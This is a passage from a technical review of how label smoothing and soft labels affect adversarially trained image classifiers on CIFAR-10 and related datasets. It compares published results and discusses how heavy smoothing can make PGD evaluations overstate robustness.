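Fu and colleagues' smoothed CIFAR-10 network did just as badly. PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained network cut the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15%, compared with 85.15% for the adversarially trained network. An attacker without access to the smoothed network's weights would therefore have done far better than one who ran 20-step PGD on them. Fu and colleagues still suggest smoothing when a quick, low level of defence is needed, because it stops most widely used attacks and reduces clean accuracy only slightly. That advice is hard to accept when such a simple attack defeats smoothing.

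Shafahi and colleagues' networks resisted transfer attacks much better, but on MNIST the improvement came from the noise. Noise alone gave 89.71% accuracy against transferred PGD, and adding smoothing or squeezing barely changed this. Smoothing alone gave only 29.33%, and raising the smoothing factor to 0.95 lowered that to 19.81%.

On CIFAR-10, their smoothed network with a noise level of 20 scored 71.58% against transferred attacks, compared with 63.39% for adversarial training. But the attacks came from another adversarially trained network, so they probably transfer better to networks trained the same way. The amount of smoothing again made little difference, since a factor of 0.2 gave 71.74% at the same noise level. Raising the noise level to 30 reduced accuracy to about 68% at both smoothing factors.

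## Does label smoothing help when added to adversarial training?

Mild label smoothing makes adversarially trained networks slightly more robust. In the best controlled test, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one percentage point. Soft labels that vary from image to image help more, especially late in training, when robust overfitting sets in. But heavy smoothing combined with one-step adversarial training can produce a network that has a high PGD score and is still easy to fool.

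### Why a fully confident target can be wrong

Adversarial training keeps an image's original label at 100% confidence even when the attack changes what the image shows, which Bartoldson and colleagues found sometimes happens. If an attack turns a horse partly into a deer, a target such as "90% horse, 8% deer" may describe the image better.

Training on hard labels also pushes a network towards more confidence than robust networks usually have. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network was often confident about images it misclassified and about CIFAR-100 images, most of which belong to none of its classes. The robust network was much less confident in both cases.

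Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, link hard labels to robust overfitting. They tracked the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights during adversarial training. It stayed almost constant until the learning rate dropped, then grew as the gap between training and test robustness widened. The gradient grows similarly in ordinary training when many labels are wrong and the network starts to memorise them. Yu and colleagues conclude that networks also memorise unsuitable labels during adversarial training. The timing is consistent with this, but the drop in the learning rate could have caused both the larger gradient and the wider gap.

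### A controlled test of uniform smoothing

Pang and colleagues changed only the smoothing factor in their standard PGD training on CIFAR-10. They tested an 18-layer ResNet and a 34-layer WideResNet at 8/255:

| Smoothing factor | ResNet, PGD | ResNet, AutoAttack | WideResNet, PGD | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58% | 48.51% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 54.04% | 48.76% | 56.88% | 52.74% |
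| 0.2 | 54.22% | 49.20% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 54.34% | 49.24% | 57.55% | 52.70% |
| 0.4 | 54.13% | 48.83% | 57.63% | 52.71% |

The best smoothing factor raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.73 points for the ResNet and 0.81 for the WideResNet, and hardly changes clean accuracy. Chance could account for part of these small gains, but all eight smoothed networks beat their unsmoothed counterparts. For the WideResNet, accuracy under PGD keeps rising up to a factor of 0.4, while accuracy under AutoAttack peaks at 0.2. A developer who chose the factor using PGD alone would therefore smooth too much.

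Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps by bringing the network's confidence closer to its accuracy. A smoothing factor of 0.2 gives the correct class a target of about 82%, and their networks classify 82% to 86% of clean images correctly. We can learn little about robust overfitting from their test, because they kept the version of each network that did best under PGD.

The benefit shrinks when developers combine smoothing with other improvements. After Pang and colleagues replaced the WideResNet's ReLU units with a smoother alternative, a smoothing factor of 0.1 added only 0.31 points under AutoAttack, and only 0.02 points in a larger WideResNet with the same change. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a factor of 0.1 for their 73.71% network, but because they used it throughout their scaling experiments, those experiments do not show how much it contributed.

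### When heavy smoothing hides a weakness

Smoothing alone can make PGD fail, and adversarial training does not always prevent this. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Guidance Through Surrogate* with a training method called Mask-AT. It adds random noise of up to six times the perturbation budget to each image, takes one FGSM step, and clips the result to the budget. The network then trains on this image with a target of only 25% for the correct class.

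Smoothing raised the accuracy of an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way from about 0% to about 75% under 20-step PGD. However, little of the perturbation in the training images comes from the attack. If the FGSM step is as long as the budget, clipping erases its effect on about two thirds of the pixel values, so their final values depend only on the noise. Mask-AT is thus close to the combination of noise and softened outputs that had already made PGD unreliable without adversarial training.

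Naseer and colleagues then developed an attack guided by a second network whose gradients are not masked. The attack pushes the target network's logits for the attacked image towards the second network's logits for that image, and away from its own logits for the clean image. They used it on WideResNets trained with heavy label smoothing, where the smoothed labels gave the correct class a probability of 25% for Mask-AT and 50% for the others.

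| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, guided attack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.5% | 44.7% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| TRADES | 53.4% | 51.9% | 28.4% | 25.4% |
| Feature scattering | 70.5% | 40.9% | 42.9% | 1.1% |
| Mask-AT | 74.5% | 29.7% | 41.2% | 1.6% |

Feature scattering is a published defence that trains on one-step attacks, chosen by how far they move a whole batch of images in the network's feature space rather than by the loss on each label. Its PGD scores are badly inflated. When Naseer and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four component attacks separately, the strongest cut accuracy to 40.84% on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on CIFAR-100. The full suite would reduce accuracy at least as much. Label smoothing is a plausible cause of the inflation, but the experiments that isolate its effect use Mask-AT, not feature scattering.

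Multi-step training largely avoids the problem. Naseer and colleagues say that heavy smoothing can still reduce robustness, citing a TRADES network on CIFAR-10 whose accuracy under their attack fell from 52.8% to 51.9%. But accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points in their five other comparisons, which cover PGD training and TRADES on three datasets.

### Labels from the network's own predictions

Uniform smoothing gives "truck" and "frog" the same share of the target for a picture of a car. A trained network can supply a more informative label. Wu, Wang and Chen take it from a running average of the weights of the network they are training:

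1. Run the averaged network on the clean image at a temperature that starts high, because its early predictions are unreliable, and falls during training.
2. Mix the resulting probabilities with the hard label, giving the predictions more weight as training goes on.
3. If the averaged network prefers a wrong class, reduce the weight of its prediction so that the correct class keeps the largest share.
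4. Use the mixed label both to generate the attack and to update the weights.

For example, if the averaged network predicts 60% "car" and 30% "truck" for a picture of a car, and its prediction has a weight of 0.7, the target is 72% car and 21% truck.

They trained 18-layer networks at 8/255 and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at the most robust point in training and at the end:

| Dataset and method | Hard labels, best | Own predictions, best | Hard labels, end | Own predictions, end |
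|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 48.81% | 50.38% | 43.19% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10% | 51.02% | 48.17% | 50.40% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 24.95% | 26.87% | 19.66% | 24.23% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.71% | 26.42% | 23.78% | 25.15% |

The gain is one to two points at the peak and up to 4.6 at the end, so these labels reduce robust overfitting but do not eliminate it. The weight averaging may account for some of the gain, because the averaged network can pass on its extra robustness through its predictions.

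Yu and colleagues keep a running average of the network's predictions instead of its weights. They mix the predictions for the clean and attacked versions of each image before averaging, then combine the average with the hard label. In their tests, uniform smoothing reduced robust overfitting only slightly.

### More smoothing for difficult images

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a small group of hard images causes much of the overfitting. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, though it lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

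Networks seem to memorise the hard images without learning much from them that helps resist attacks. A network trained adversarially on only the 10,000 hardest images had 8.68% robust accuracy on the test set, which is worse than random guessing, while one trained on the 10,000 easiest had 39.56%. Ordinary training worked about equally well on both sets, with clean accuracy of 77.60% and 78.46%.

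Lee and colleagues soften the labels of hard images rather than discard the images. They train with hard labels for 90 epochs and count how often the network misclassifies each clean image. They rescale the counts into scores from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest, then continue training with labels softened in proportion to the scores. If the hardest image gets a target of 50% for its correct class, an image with a score of 0.5 gets 75%, and the easiest keeps 100%.

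They measured the gains with Adaptive Auto Attack, which is a different attack from AutoAttack. The uniform labels in this table have the same average amount of smoothing as the labels based on difficulty:

| Dataset and method | Hard labels | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 51.80% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08% | 54.02% | 55.19% |
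| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 27.36% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.05% | 27.83% | 29.68% |
| SVHN, PGD training | 35.20% | 38.44% | 42.01% |

Smoothing labels by difficulty raises accuracy by one to seven points, while uniform smoothing does little on CIFAR. The SVHN network's accuracy rose by almost 24 points under PGD but by only seven under the stronger attack, which means much of the apparent gain under PGD was false.

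In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison with longer training, smoothing by difficulty reached 53.98%, or 55.91% with weight averaging added. Labels from averaged past predictions reached 52.84% to 52.94%, and a method combining distillation with weight averaging reached 53.49%. When Lee and colleagues added their labels to three stronger versions of adversarial training, the gains shrank to between 0.5 and 1 point.

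### Sharper labels for difficult classes

Average accuracy can hide classes that are very easy to attack. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by smoothing labels less for hard classes than for easy ones. The paper compares two 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with 20% smoothing for every class and the other with 5% for hard classes and 35% for easy ones. With the varied smoothing, accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on the hardest class and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the second hardest, while the average hardly changed (52.12% to 52.36%).

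Their full method takes soft labels from a larger robust teacher and sets a separate temperature for each class. After each epoch, it lowers the temperature for classes on which the student's loss is above average, which makes their labels sharper, and raises it for the others. They compared it with distillation that treats all classes alike:

| 18-layer CIFAR-10 network | Average, AutoAttack | Worst class, AutoAttack |
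|---|---|---|
| PGD training, hard labels | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| Teacher's labels | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| Teacher's labels, adjusted by class | 50.25% | 31.00% |

The teacher's labels improve both average and worst-class robustness. Adjusting them by class raises worst-class robustness by another 5.5 points but lowers the average by one point, so it mostly moves robustness from easy classes to hard ones. That may be worthwhile if an attacker can choose which class to target.

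Lee and colleagues soften labels for hard images to improve average robustness, while Zhao and colleagues sharpen labels for hard classes to improve robustness on the weakest class. Hard images are probably most common in hard classes, so the two methods would often push the same label in opposite directions.

### Do soft labels preserve shared features?

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that soft labels help networks keep features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the "truck" logit for a picture of a car, which a hard label penalises. Late in training, the network can reduce its training loss further by relying less on wheels and more on features unique to cars, such as the shape of the roof. If an attack then disguises the roof,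 the network has few other features by which to identify the car. A soft label that gives "truck" a small probability penalises the use of wheels less.

To measure this, they calculated how much each internal feature contributes to each class's logit on attacked images, then added up the similarities between classes. A CIFAR-10 network scored 25.6 when its robust accuracy peaked at 47.8%. By the end of training, the score had fallen to 9.0 and robust accuracy to 42.5%. With a teacher's soft labels, the score changed little between that peak and the end of training.

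They also analysed a linear model with three classes, in which each class has its own feature and each pair of classes shares another. Above a certain perturbation budget, adversarial training with hard labels gives the shared features zero weight, even though using them would improve robust accuracy. Label smoothing raises that threshold.

Shared features and robustness decline together, but the measurements do not establish that one causes the other. The linear model does not fully explain robust overfitting, because it minimises the average loss over all possible data and so has no gap between training and test images. It also treats the classes symmetrically and smooths their labels uniformly, so it does not explain why smoothing that treats trucks and frogs differently works better.

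### Do soft labels smooth the loss?

Zhong and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how quickly the training loss can change as the weights change. Suppose no logit can change by more than L per unit of change in the weights. With a hard label, the loss can then change by up to 2L per unit. With a soft label, the limit is 2L times the share of the target held by classes whose probabilities rise. Probabilities sum to 1, so they cannot all rise at once. If the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of nine others, at least one class is left out, so the share is at most 99% and the limit falls to 1.98L.

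A guaranteed reduction of 1% is too small to explain much. The theorem also concerns changes to the weights, not the pixels, so it does not show that an attacker has to change the image more. It does not cover sudden jumps in the gradient, which occur when a small change to the weights makes a different attack the strongest one. *PRBench* (2025) describes a theory by Xiao and others in which such jumps contribute to robust overfitting. Softening the labels does not change the limit that Zhong and colleagues derive for these jumps.

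Their experiments give stronger support for soft labels than the theorem does, though only against sparse attacks. The experiments used self-adaptive training, which takes its labels from a running average of the network's past predictions. It raised robust accuracy against changes to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 29.3% with one-step training and from 36.2% to 55.5% with 20-step training. In the 20-step case, clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.4%. Self-adaptive training also weights some images more than others, so the soft labels may not account for the whole gain.
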